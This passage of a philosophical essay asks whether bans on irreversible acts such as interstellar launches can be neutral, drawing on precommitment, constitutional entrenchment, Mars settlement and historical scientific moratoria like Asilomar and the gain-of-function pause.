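Patten bases neutrality on a particular liberal value, that everyone should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold, and doesn't claim that neutrality is valuable from every point of view. The state therefore has no reason to be neutral towards people who want to deny others that opportunity. A party that wanted to seize every star could not demand neutral treatment, but a sect that wanted one remote planet probably could. Patten thinks restrictions on religious commitments are especially harmful, and that a state should adopt them only when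 they are the least burdensome way to achieve a compelling goal. The sect could ask why the drafters need a total ban if they could inspect its ship and limit its cargo.

The group could also appeal to Rawls's view of public goods that justice doesn't require. He thought the people who benefit from such goods should pay for them, and that the state is no more justified in making others pay than in making them cover someone else's private expenses. The group might say that the ban makes it bear the burden of a 10,000-year deliberation that other people want. The reply is that a fair division of the stars is a matter of justice. That is a reasonable defence of a ban that lasts until people agree on a division, but a weaker defence of one that lasts until they discover the meaning of life.

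### How a pause could become permanent

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would change society far more than its supporters admit. Many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they can add up to something that people could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around the car. Hanson argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, enough to deserve the name "world government".

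Ord guesses that the best route to existential security is the bare minimum of binding constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But his examples of steps that need careful thought beforehand include genetic improvements to human biology and the freedom to adopt new biological forms. Millions of people might attempt these changes in ordinary clinics, so constraints meant to stop one or two countries would not be enough.

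Hanson also fears that during the pause people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would start to regard it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the pause might last forever.

Research on status quo bias, an unjustified preference for whatever already exists, gives this fear some support. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one. People who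 grew up under a moratorium might prefer it for equally poor reasons, although choosing an electricity tariff is very different from choosing humanity's future.

If ending the ban takes a two-thirds majority, even a slow change in attitudes could make it permanent. Suppose 10% of people initially want to keep the ban forever, and in each 30-year generation one in 20 of the others comes to agree. Supporters of a permanent ban could then block its repeal after six generations, or 180 years, though they wouldn't become a majority until about 360 years had passed. By then most people would approve of the ban, but their approval would be weak evidence that it was good, for the same reason that the vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence that being a vampire is good.

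One reply to Hanson is that people seem able to live in a static world, since most human societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly. But that history is just as much a reason to expect the pause to last.

Hanson and his critics also disagree about what a good future contains. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by copies of human minds, which many readers find dystopian. He would still prefer that future, even with no constraints on it, to a long reflection that never ended. Some supporters of reflection would choose the opposite, and neither side can present its preference as neutral.

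Felix Stocker, another critic of the long reflection, doubts that humanity could eliminate existential risk beforehand without making momentous and irreversible decisions. It might have to create a global government or accept a single dominant power, with enough authority to stop people from acting in their own interests. If so, people would settle one of the largest questions about their future before the period reserved for thinking about it began. Stocker also asks why, if everyone could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project, they would ever want to stop.

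His first objection is serious for Ord's plan, in which security comes before reflection. It is less serious for a treaty that bans only interstellar launches, because existing governments could adopt that without first eliminating every other danger. They would then have to deliberate in a world that was still unsafe.

### Whether a static society would think less well

A society that stopped growing and competing might get worse at finding the truth, although supporters of a pause assume that more time will help people reach better answers. Competition tests beliefs, because companies lose money when they misunderstand their customers and armies lose battles when they misunderstand their enemies. Without most of these tests, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable to believe, signalled loyalty or helped a group demand resources, even if they were false. Japan's rulers cut off most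 contact with the outside world from the 1630s to the 1850s, and this seems not to have led to any great philosophical breakthrough.

Practical work rewards habits that are also useful in moral philosophy, such as following a chain of reasoning and admitting mistakes. Some moral questions also depend on facts, such as what people do when others give them more freedom. Both points hold even if, as one could object, commercial and military success don't reveal moral truths, since a rich country isn't necessarily a good one.

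Growth affects the tone of moral debate too. At 2% a year, incomes double in about 35 years, so most people can become richer without taking anything from anyone else. If total income is fixed, a group can gain only what others lose, so it has a strong incentive to argue that it deserves more. People might then make many moral arguments whose conclusions they chose in advance.

MacAskill hopes that migration would provide a different test, since people's moves from one society to another are some evidence of which is better. But he also suggests that international rules might prevent any country from growing populous enough to dominate the rest. The most attractive countries might then have to turn migrants away, and the test would stop working where it was most informative. A society can also attract migrants by enriching itself in ways that harm its neighbours.

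Even a small loss of reliability could remove the reason to wait. In the settlement fleet example, launching immediately is worth 17, while waiting for a verdict that is right 70% of the time is worth 18. If stagnation reduced the verdict's reliability to 65%, waiting would be worth 15.

The strength of this objection depends on what the moratorium forbids. Ord expects progress in most areas to continue during the reflection, and a ban on interstellar probes would not limit growth for a long time. If humanity's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take more than 1,500 years to reach the sun's total output. A moratorium that also forbade building a Dyson swarm would limit growth much sooner, because after about 460 years at the same rate, people would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The objection is therefore weak against a few decades' ban on interstellar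 launches, but much stronger against a general pause that lasts for millennia.

### A shorter list of bans, and what permission needs

Hanson mainly argues against trying to stop all practically irreversible change. He grants that people could perhaps delay a few especially important acts to think harder about them. A ban on interstellar probes might fit this description, particularly if launchers need so much energy that other countries can see them. A ban on self-modification fits it much less well, since governments might have to watch clinics and computers everywhere.

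Supporters of a short list of bans should admit that it would keep a few large options open but let many smaller ones close. While people deliberated about what to do with the stars, their languages, religions and families would go on changing, and some of those changes would be irreversible in practice.

Permission also needs enforcement. If opponents could sabotage the launcher or seize the fuel, the group's permission would be of little use. Someone would have to guard the site, punish saboteurs and perhaps defend the group's title to whatever it reached. A government that did this would use force to support one view of the future, just as it would by stopping the launch.

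Enforcing a ban is more intrusive than protecting a launch, though. A government might only have to guard a few sites to protect a launch, but to prevent every launch it would need to know what everyone capable of building a launcher was doing, including people far from Earth. So the group is right that a ban usually takes more policing, but permitting launches also means interfering with people who try to stop them.

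A moratorium also has an advantage even if it isn't neutral. If it ends, people can still choose whether to launch, whereas after a launch they can no longer leave the destination untouched. This is a good reason to prefer the moratorium, but it depends on the ban ending, and it offers little to someone who dies before then.

The drafters could reduce the unfairness by giving the group something in return. Patten describes an "evenhanded" local government that builds a skateboard park for some residents and comparable facilities, such as swimming pools and squash courts, for others. Similarly, a framework could ban interstellar launches but let the group build settlements within the solar system, or reserve a share of the stars for it to use after the ban ends. The group might still object to the ban.

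### Can abstaining be the neutral option?

A recent dispute in bioethics concerns whether people who want to settle space should have to prove their case. Häyry (2026), in *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, relies on the precautionary principle, under which an activity that threatens serious harm of unknown likelihood should go ahead only after someone has established that the risk is low enough to manage. The burden of proof therefore falls on would-be settlers. Their opponents have to make the danger comprehensible but not describe it in detail.

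Häyry is mostly concerned with ships that would take generations to reach another star. People can return from the Moon in days and from Mars in six to nine months, so the first settlers there could give meaningful consent. On a journey to another star, the founders' descendants would have no choice, and even the founders' own consent is doubtful. Häyry compares the founders' decision to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought a free society could forbid.

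Häyry expects life on board to become authoritarian, because waste or rebellion could endanger the ship. Its rulers might decide who could have children, order people to make fatal repairs and forbid anyone to end their own life while the mission needed them. He denies that the happiness of people who eventually arrived could justify this treatment of the generations in between. Longer lives or suspended animation might avoid the problem, but he regards plans that depend on them as mostly wishful thinking. He concludes that colonising other worlds is irrational and immoral, and that people should abandon the idea.

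Steven Firth replied that the precautionary principle doesn't suit long-term activities such as settling space, because it treats abstaining as ethically neutral. Firth thinks that if human settlement in space is a moral failure, the fault lies with missions planned without ethical, social and philosophical considerations, not with space exploration itself.

Firth's objection seems right. Children born on Earth under a ban don't consent to it, any more than children born on a starship consent to the voyage. If staying on one planet leaves humanity exposed to extinction, the precautionary principle could just as well put the burden of proof on people who want to stay. If applied to both choices, the principle might forbid both, much as von Wright's closure rule could forbid both launching a probe and not launching one. To avoid this, people would have to compare the two risks, and the burden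 of proof would then have little effect on the decision.

The two choices still differ. A 50-year ban exposes people to 50 more years of whatever danger comes from staying on one planet, but a later generation could lift it, whereas the founders of a starship would commit every generation until it arrived. Häyry's argument can't justify a ban on all first moves in space, though, because a self-replicating probe with a 30-gram payload carries no passengers who could be oppressed. He also acknowledges that his account of the dangers is mainly speculative.

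Häyry's wider views would also make a poor basis for a neutral ban. He has written elsewhere as an antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to create new people, and he admits that criticism of ordinary parenthood has never been popular. A framework could more easily adopt the narrower principle that nobody should condemn unborn people to servitude, which many parents would accept.

One can defend waiting without claiming that it is neutral. In *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, Schwartz (2020) argues that humanity has an obligation in principle to settle space to ensure its long-term survival. But Schwartz expects that, for the foreseeable future, settlements won't be an effective way to do this and could wrongfully exploit settlers and their descendants. Schwartz would put science first in the meantime. Häyry and Schwartz could both support a ban today, but if a settlement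 could survive without Earth, Schwartz would have a reason to lift the ban, while Häyry would still object to the voyage. Because its supporters could disagree about whether to lift it, such a ban would be easier to adopt than to end.

### The reversal test

People might prefer to wait only because waiting is familiar. Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect this kind of bias. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

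Bostrom and Ord use human intelligence as their example. People who oppose a safe way of raising it rarely want to lower it, so they need a reason to think it is currently about right.

The test is awkward to apply to space settlement because the number of settled star systems is zero and can't go lower. It works better when applied to the expected date of the first launch. Suppose that without any new policy, someone would launch in 2100. A person who opposes both hastening and delaying the launch has to explain what is special about 2100. Supporters of a moratorium don't have this problem, since they want a later date, and neither do people who want to leave as soon as possible.

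Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which asks what people would do if nature changed the quantity first. Suppose a cloud of dust is about to drift across the solar system and delay the first launch by a century. Would it be good to build tougher probes that could leave on time? If so, and the cloud then disappeared, would it be good to hold back the tougher probes, which could now leave early? Someone who answers yes and then no has a strong reason to favour an earlier launch even without the cloud. A supporter of a moratorium can pass the test by welcoming the cloud, but they then admit that they want the delay for its benefits and not just to leave things as they are.

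"Leaving things as they are" is ambiguous. Bostrom and Ord distinguish the present level of a quantity from what will happen if nobody intervenes. A ban on settling other stars looks like the status quo in the first sense, because nobody has settled one yet, while permission looks like it in the second, because someone may launch if nobody intervenes. Each side can therefore accuse the other of wanting to interfere.

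A supporter of waiting can also accept that the present isn't ideal but argue that changing it is too risky. Bostrom and Ord warn that uncertainty includes unexpected benefits as well as harms, so it favours the status quo only if the harms are larger on average. But quasi-option value can justify waiting even if settlement will probably be good, so supporters of a pause don't have to believe that an empty galaxy is best. Someone who wants a permanent ban can't use this argument.

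The reversal test applies to quantities that can vary continuously, and Bostrom and Ord say that it is less conclusive for very large changes. The choice whether to launch is neither continuous nor small. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test needs modification, that Bostrom and Ord missed a way of meeting its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer cases than they thought. The test is probably most useful for reviewing a moratorium that already exists. If the ban had 50 years left to run, and its supporters opposed both shortening and lengthening it, they would need a better reason for keeping the end date than that it had already been set.

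### What each rule closes

Neither a ban nor a permission is neutral in its effects, but they don't close the same things.

| Rule and outcome | What it closes | For whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban that ends | Launching during the ban | People who want to leave | Until the ban ends, or for life if they die first |
| A ban that never ends | Settlement of other stars | Everyone who would have wanted it, including later generations | Until people change their minds or someone evades the ban |
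| Permission, and someone launches | Other uses of the destination | Everyone else with a claim or a plan, including later generations | Possibly as long as civilisation lasts |
| Permission, and nobody launches | Nothing yet | Nobody | Until the first launch |

The comparison depends heavily on how likely a temporary ban is to become permanent. In the example of the settlement fleet, a permanent ban is exactly as bad for the group as a rival that launches first and leaves nothing, so the same limits apply. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of the ban becoming permanent is below about 53% when deliberation is certain to find the truth, or below about 29% when deliberation has only a 50% chance of finding it. A ban that stopped rivals but had a 60% chance of lasting forever would be no better for the group than the race it replaced.

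Unlike an irrevocable launch, even a permanent ban could be reversed later, as long as people could still build probes. If they changed their minds after 1,000 years, they would have lost some distant galaxies and whatever their ancestors might have done in the meantime, but they could still reach the remaining stars. The main danger of a permanent ban is that nobody would want to end it.

This difference supports a ban most clearly for self-replicating probes, because a launch could affect everyone and a ban of a few decades would stop very few people from doing anything they could otherwise have done. It gives much less support to a ban on self-modification, because most private changes to a person's own mind leave other people's options open.

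## When an irreversible commitment is desirable

People may do better by giving up an option for good if they would choose badly later, or if others would act differently because the option exists. The option-value model assumes that neither is the case. Under those assumptions, an extra option can never hurt, because the person who has it can leave it unused. People may also have to accept one irreversible loss to avoid a worse one.

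### Binding oneself

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears and ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment, in which someone acts now to make a later decision more likely. In his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster counted an act as precommitment only if it changed something in the outside world, because a smoker who has failed to quit five times has little reason to trust a sixth resolution. In *Ulysses Revisited*, he says people want protection from passion, changes in their preferences, and their predictable tendency to abandon plans when the time comes.

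The economist Thomas Schelling was interested in how binding oneself affects other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim's promise to keep quiet is worthless because he could break it once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a crime of his own, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he went to the police. Similarly, *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* points out that governments that bind themselves to repay loans can borrow more cheaply than those that remain free to default.

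Countries that feared one another's space probes could use Schelling's idea by each building launchers that worked only with a key held by the others. None would then have to launch early for fear of coming second.

The case for irreversible commitment is harder to apply to a whole society than to one person. In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in the story because the Sirens' song drives people mad, but in politics each side usually thinks the other's judgment is impaired.

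In 1979, Elster came close to claiming that constitutions are a society's way of tying itself to the mast. He withdrew this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) for two reasons. First, people who write constitutions mostly bind others, including their opponents and later generations. A person may have a part that plans ahead and restrains the rest, but society, Elster wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id", and no group in it has a natural claim to speak for the general interest. Second, he doubted that constitutions bind at all, since nobody outside a society enforces them. An AGI that enforced a constitution effectively, as MacAskill describes, could remove this second doubt, and it would then matter much more who had written the constitution.

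Spinoza compared Ulysses to the kings of Persia, who could not repeal their own laws, and cited Daniel 6. The example is unfortunate because in that chapter jealous officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree that they know Daniel will break. Darius spends the day trying to save him, but has to throw him to the lions because nobody can revoke the law.

The case for precommitment is therefore strongest when people bind only themselves, for a short time, against a temptation they can foresee. Even Thomas Jefferson, who thought laws should expire with the generation that made them, allowed people to bind themselves. Ulysses needed the ropes only until his ship had passed the Sirens' island, but a commitment about the stars could bind people for millions of years.

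### Rights that no majority can remove

A majority can vote to end voting. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, more than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. The act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament.

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 tries to make some commitments irreversible. In the English text of Constitute Project's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, Article 79(2) requires two-thirds majorities in both chambers for any amendment. Article 79(3) forbids some amendments whatever the majority, including any that affect the division of the country into states or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those articles cover human dignity and principles such as democracy and the rule of law, according to *Inviolable* in the government-backed guide Facts about Germany. Parliament has amended other parts of the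 Basic Law many times.

Lawyers call such provisions entrenchment clauses. The argument for Article 79(3) is that it takes one option from later majorities to keep all the options that depend on holding another election. It is hard to know how well such a clause would have worked in 1933, when the government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers filled the building during the vote.

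The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the best-known case against taking such questions away from voters. He mainly argues against courts striking down laws, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to a clause that no majority can change. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron points out that people disagree about democracy itself, including the voting age, campaign finance and what the majority owes to minorities. He imagines that Britain's politicians cannot agree on a voting system and the Queen imposes proportional representation. Even if the new system is more democratic, he says, the people have lost something because somebody else decided for them. When voters settle the question themselves, as New Zealand's did in two referendums, they can at least say that any mistake was their own.

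Waldron argues that a libertarian and a social democrat could not choose institutions by how well the institutions protect rights, because the two would disagree about which results count as good.

Dorf (2012) raises a similar problem for constitutional rights meant to prevent moral backsliding: "rot is in the eye of the beholder". Entrenchment protects whatever its authors believe. In March 1861, for example, Congress tried to protect slavery by approving an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish it in the states. Only a few states ratified the 1861 amendment before the Civil War overtook it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead.

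The usual defence of entrenchment is that majorities sometimes panic. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), the philosopher János Kis reports Waldron's reply that panics pass, so making parliament wait before voting would be enough. This favours a temporary ban over a permanent one. But waiting helps only if the opposition can still campaign meanwhile, which it could not do in Germany after March 1933.

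Kis thinks Waldron's argument would also rule out elected parliaments, although Waldron accepts them, because members of parliament can outvote what most citizens want and citizens do not give them binding instructions. Kis suggests that people can have good reason to bind themselves to a procedure if they think it is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions, even if they do not think the people who designed it were saner than later voters. That is a better argument than Ulysses's, but it still requires some agreement about which decisions are correct, or at least about what makes a procedure reliable.

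Waldron himself says that democracy requires everyone to have the right to participate on equal terms. An entrenched right to vote or speak is therefore easier to defend than an entrenched economic system, because later majorities need these rights to count as majorities. But making a principle permanent doesn't settle what it means, so somebody must still interpret it. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court had to decide whether an amendment allowing secret wiretaps without court review violated the principles that Article 79(3) makes permanent. It upheld the amendment, but three of the eight judges dissented.

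### Settlement as insurance against extinction

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb defends an irreversible act because it could prevent a greater irreversible loss. His *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* answers Ian Stoner, who argued in 2017 that people should not colonise Mars because they would damage an object of great scientific interest. Gottlieb accepts for the sake of argument that this is a moral reason against going, but thinks that humanity's survival outweighs it.

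Gottlieb asks us to imagine that archaeologists find a new pyramid containing a vial that is our best hope of curing cancer. They cannot reach the vial without destroying the pyramid and everything else in it. He thinks most people would go ahead even if the chance of a cure were only 30%, which he considers a conservative estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success. If a chance to cure cancer justifies destroying the pyramid, he argues, a similar chance to save the human race justifies disturbing Mars.

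Stoner objected that settlers would take war and environmental destruction to Mars, and that people could survive an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs without leaving Earth. Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, and that the real alternative to a colony is a huge system of bunkers with supplies for thousands of years. He adds that a distant colony could escape a pandemic. He thinks people should start as soon as they can because a colony would take decades to build, and he compares waiting to putting off buying health insurance until you are dying.

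Schwartz rejects several arguments that we owe future generations no such protection, but doubts that settlements will provide it for the foreseeable future. Gottlieb's own figures give this doubt some support. To work as insurance, a colony would have to survive without supplies from Earth. He cites an estimate that it would need about 5,000 people to last, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether humans can reliably reproduce in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. If they can't, he suggests building spinning centres in orbit to create artificial gravity. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), Gottlieb cites a minimum of a century to build a colony that could feed a million people, which would be too late to protect against this century's risks.

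The value of a Mars colony also depends on which risks it would protect against. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in ten from AI that does not share human values. An AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars. If a colonisation project with a 30% chance of success could be completed today and would give full protection against pandemics, it would reduce this century's risk by about one percentage point. That would be an enormous benefit, but spending the money on preventing pandemics might achieve more. Gottlieb says a full argument for a duty to colonise Mars would have to make such comparisons.

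Schwartz adds that settlement would be wrong if it reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children. This is a difficulty for the insurance argument, because a colony of 5,000 that had to replace its own population would have a strong motive to interfere with those decisions.

### Goods that depend on finality

Some benefits disappear if people can change their minds. Suppose two armed factions are considering a peace settlement. Each would gain 10 from a lasting peace but lose 40 if it disarmed and the other side then reopened the settlement. If the chance of that is *p*, and staying armed is worth nothing, disarming is worth

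10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

Disarming is worth more than zero only if *p*, the chance that a new government reopens the settlement, is below 0.2. If any new government could reopen it and *p* were 0.3, disarming would be worth −5 and both factions would keep their weapons. The option to reconsider would then prevent the outcome they want. If they could reduce *p* to 0.1, disarming would be worth 5.

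This is one reason some constitutions make amnesties unamendable. Ghana's 1992 constitution, which ended eleven years of military rule, protects the leaders of past coups from prosecution and forbids parliament to change that protection. Power has since passed peacefully between rival parties several times, though one country's experience is not enough to show that the amnesty was necessary.

The victims bear much of the burden of such a settlement, and they may have had little influence over it. The commitment may need to last only as long as somebody could restart the war. In 1986 and 1987 Argentina passed laws that ended most prosecutions of officers for crimes under its military dictatorship. Congress annulled those laws in 2003, when the armed forces were much weaker, and civilian government survived.

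Having a child is a more familiar example, since parents who treated the first five years as a trial period could not give a child much security. But that security may depend more on parents not wanting to leave than on their being unable to. In 2008 Nebraska passed a law that let parents leave a child at a hospital without being prosecuted, but neglected to set an age limit. Parents and guardians left about three dozen children, many of them teenagers, before legislators restricted the law to babies up to 30 days old. The state had more than 400,000 children, so almost nobody left a child while the law allowed it.

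The comparison with parenthood is also limited because parents commit themselves to a child, while a group that launches a probe commits everyone else to the result. The group might say that its colony would have value only if nobody could call it back, but that would not explain why others should accept the loss.

### When commitment beats delay

A simple comparison shows what a permanent commitment has to achieve. Let *s* be the chance that later people will have good reason to want the lost option back, and *L* the loss if they do. Let *w* be the chance that the opportunity to commit will disappear during a delay, and *D* the loss if it does. If nothing else differs, committing now is better than waiting when

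*wD* > *sL*

If there is a 10% chance of losing the opportunity and a one-in-1,000 chance that later people will want the option back, people should commit unless *L* is more than 100 times *D*. The formula leaves out who bears the loss and who estimates the probabilities, and these are the main concerns of Elster and Waldron. Four conditions cover both the comparison and their objections:

1. **Almost no moral or political view wants the option given up.** This keeps *s* small and means that the commitment overrides few people's convictions. Agreement is not proof, since nearly everyone once accepted slavery, so the agreement should include people who have thought about the matter from very different starting points.
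2. **The window is closing.** If people could make the same commitment just as easily in 50 years, they should usually wait. In a peace negotiation, the window may be the short time in which both sides are willing to sign.
3. **Those bound have a say.** Later generations cannot vote on a commitment before it binds them. It should at least leave them able to argue about its meaning and to govern themselves in other respects.
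4. **The commitment keeps more options than it removes.** People have to weigh the options as well as count them. A ban on abolishing elections removes one law and protects the means of changing thousands of others.

If time is running out but people disagree deeply about the option, a temporary ban is usually safer than an irreversible commitment, because it keeps the option open without requiring anyone to decide what later people should want. The exception is when the benefit depends on the commitment being final, since a temporary one might then achieve nothing.

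### A permanent ban on slavery of any mind

A ban on enslaving any mind, digital or biological, seems like an easy case for an irreversible commitment, because hardly any serious moral view now defends slavery. The ban would also do well on the other conditions.

There might be little time to ban the ownership of digital minds before an economy depends on them. The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. By then the wealth of the South depended on them, and abolition took a war. An economy could come to depend on digital minds much faster, because owners could copy them. A ban would also protect deliberation, since a slave cannot take part in it freely. It would mostly restrict would-be owners, who could argue against it before it passed. The minds it protected might not exist yet, but without a ban they might never have a say in anything.

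Slavery is hard to define for digital minds. The League of Nations' 1926 Slavery Convention defines it as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". For digital minds, those powers might include selling, copying, editing and switching them off. A permanent ban on all of these could prevent people from correcting a dangerous AI system, an option many people want to keep. This wide version of the ban therefore fails the first condition, and it might fail the fourth if such a system then took control.

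Another disputed case is a mind designed to enjoy serving people. Some would call this slavery with the resistance removed, while others would see nothing wrong with a contented worker. People have had little time to think about such minds, so they have no settled agreement to entrench.

A narrower ban would be better. It could permanently forbid forcing a mind to work if it can suffer and wants to stop, while letting future people decide which systems have minds and what control safety requires. Like Article 79(3), it would fix principles but not every detail, and it would have the same weakness. Whoever decided which systems could suffer would have great power over both the minds and their owners, so the ban would need to let voters challenge those decisions.

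### An early Mars colony

Founding a self-sufficient colony on Mars is less desirable because it would give up two options that a substantial number of people value. One is an undisturbed Mars, which Stoner wants to protect. The other is an Earth without an independent and possibly hostile neighbour, which Deudney wants to keep.

The political opportunity to settle Mars might pass, even though the planet will still be there in a century. Gottlieb notes that President Nixon cancelled the Apollo programme, and fears that support for a long project could fade when governments change. If a working colony would reduce risk by one percentage point per century, each decade of delay would forgo about a tenth of a point. Someone who shares Bostrom's priorities would consider that a very large loss, but the figure assumes that the colony could already work, which Schwartz doubts.

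As on Häyry's starships, the founders' children could not consent, and those who grew up in low gravity might be unable to live comfortably on Earth. Gottlieb also accepts that a colony might have to allow less freedom than people have on Earth, though he thinks some forms of protest, including strikes, could still be safe. But he quotes another philosopher's dilemma, that a colony might be too illiberal to be worth founding or too liberal to survive.

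The colony does best on the fourth condition. If it worked, it would preserve every option that depends on humanity surviving, and it would leave most of Mars and all the other stars unclaimed. But people can get some of the benefit without committing to a colony. A small research station whose crew returned to Earth could test farming and recycling. Experiments with animals could show whether mammals reproduce normally in low gravity. The station's crew might contaminate Mars, so the station would not be fully reversible, but nobody would have to be born there to find out whether a colony could last.

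## Moratoria that scientists called for

Scientists have several times asked one another to stop research that might do permanent damage. The research involved bacteria, viruses and embryos, but a moratorium on irreversible first moves would raise the same practical questions of whether people would obey it and how it would end.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to have bacteria copy it. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, who formed a small committee.

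The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The Berg letter, as it is now known, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The letter urged caution about using other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop.

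The committee feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so nobody could be sure of recovering a new gene once it escaped. The committee admitted that this risk was only potential and that the pause would delay worthwhile research, including some of its members' own. Two of its eleven members, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique.

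The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to prevent the spread, with no fixed end date. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year, and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a group to write guidelines. Scientists therefore knew roughly when the pause would be reviewed and who might write the rules.

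Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, while the highest required airlocks and showers. Scientists could also use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Because nobody could yet measure the risks, the participants wanted standards that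 started strict and could be revised as people learned more. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

NIH (1976) replaced these recommendations with stricter guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after the letter. The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded. Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply too (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that took no federal money did not have to. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

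### What Asilomar left out

The participants at Asilomar asked whether the pause should end and, if so, how to do the work with the least risk to laboratory workers, the public and other species. The organisers had excluded the questions of whether anyone should alter human genes and whether governments might use the new methods to make weapons. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the pause, although the issues went well beyond their expertise.

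NIH consulted more widely before it issued the guidelines, taking advice from specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. But it asked them whether the draft struck the right balance between safety and the benefits of research, which was still mostly the question scientists had posed.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then appointed a panel of local residents to study them. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This is some evidence that the scientists' answer on safety was not merely self-serving, but it is not evidence about the larger questions, because the council, like the scientists, had asked about safety.

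*A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), by the organisers of a summit on genome editing held that year, makes a similar complaint about more recent debates. It proposes to stop putting science and technology first and to consider a wider range of questions.

The criticism is fair, but the pause ended in large part because the question was narrow. Biologists could breed a bacterium meant to die outside the laboratory and then test whether it did. They could not have tested whether people ought to redesign living things, and a pause that depended on the answer might still be in force. A moratorium meant to protect a long reflection would face this difficulty in full, because it exists to give people time for the larger questions.

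### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed work could make a dangerous virus deadlier or more contagious, but some scientists think it would help them prepare for pandemics. In January 2012, after two laboratories had produced more contagious forms of bird flu, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments and the public discussed it. The pause lasted about a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the US policies that followed.

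The US government imposed the next pause, although scientists had asked for one. In 2014 its laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at NIH. That July a group of scientists called for limits on work that might create a pandemic virus, and hundreds of others signed their statement. A rival group defended the research as safe and necessary.

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could make the viruses behind flu, SARS and MERS more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The worry was that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic, which no government could undo. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, though NIH later exempted ten of them.

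This pause was to last until the government finished a review. An advisory board commissioned a risk analysis of about 1,000 pages and concluded in May 2016 that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a system for reviewing the most worrying proposals before funding them.

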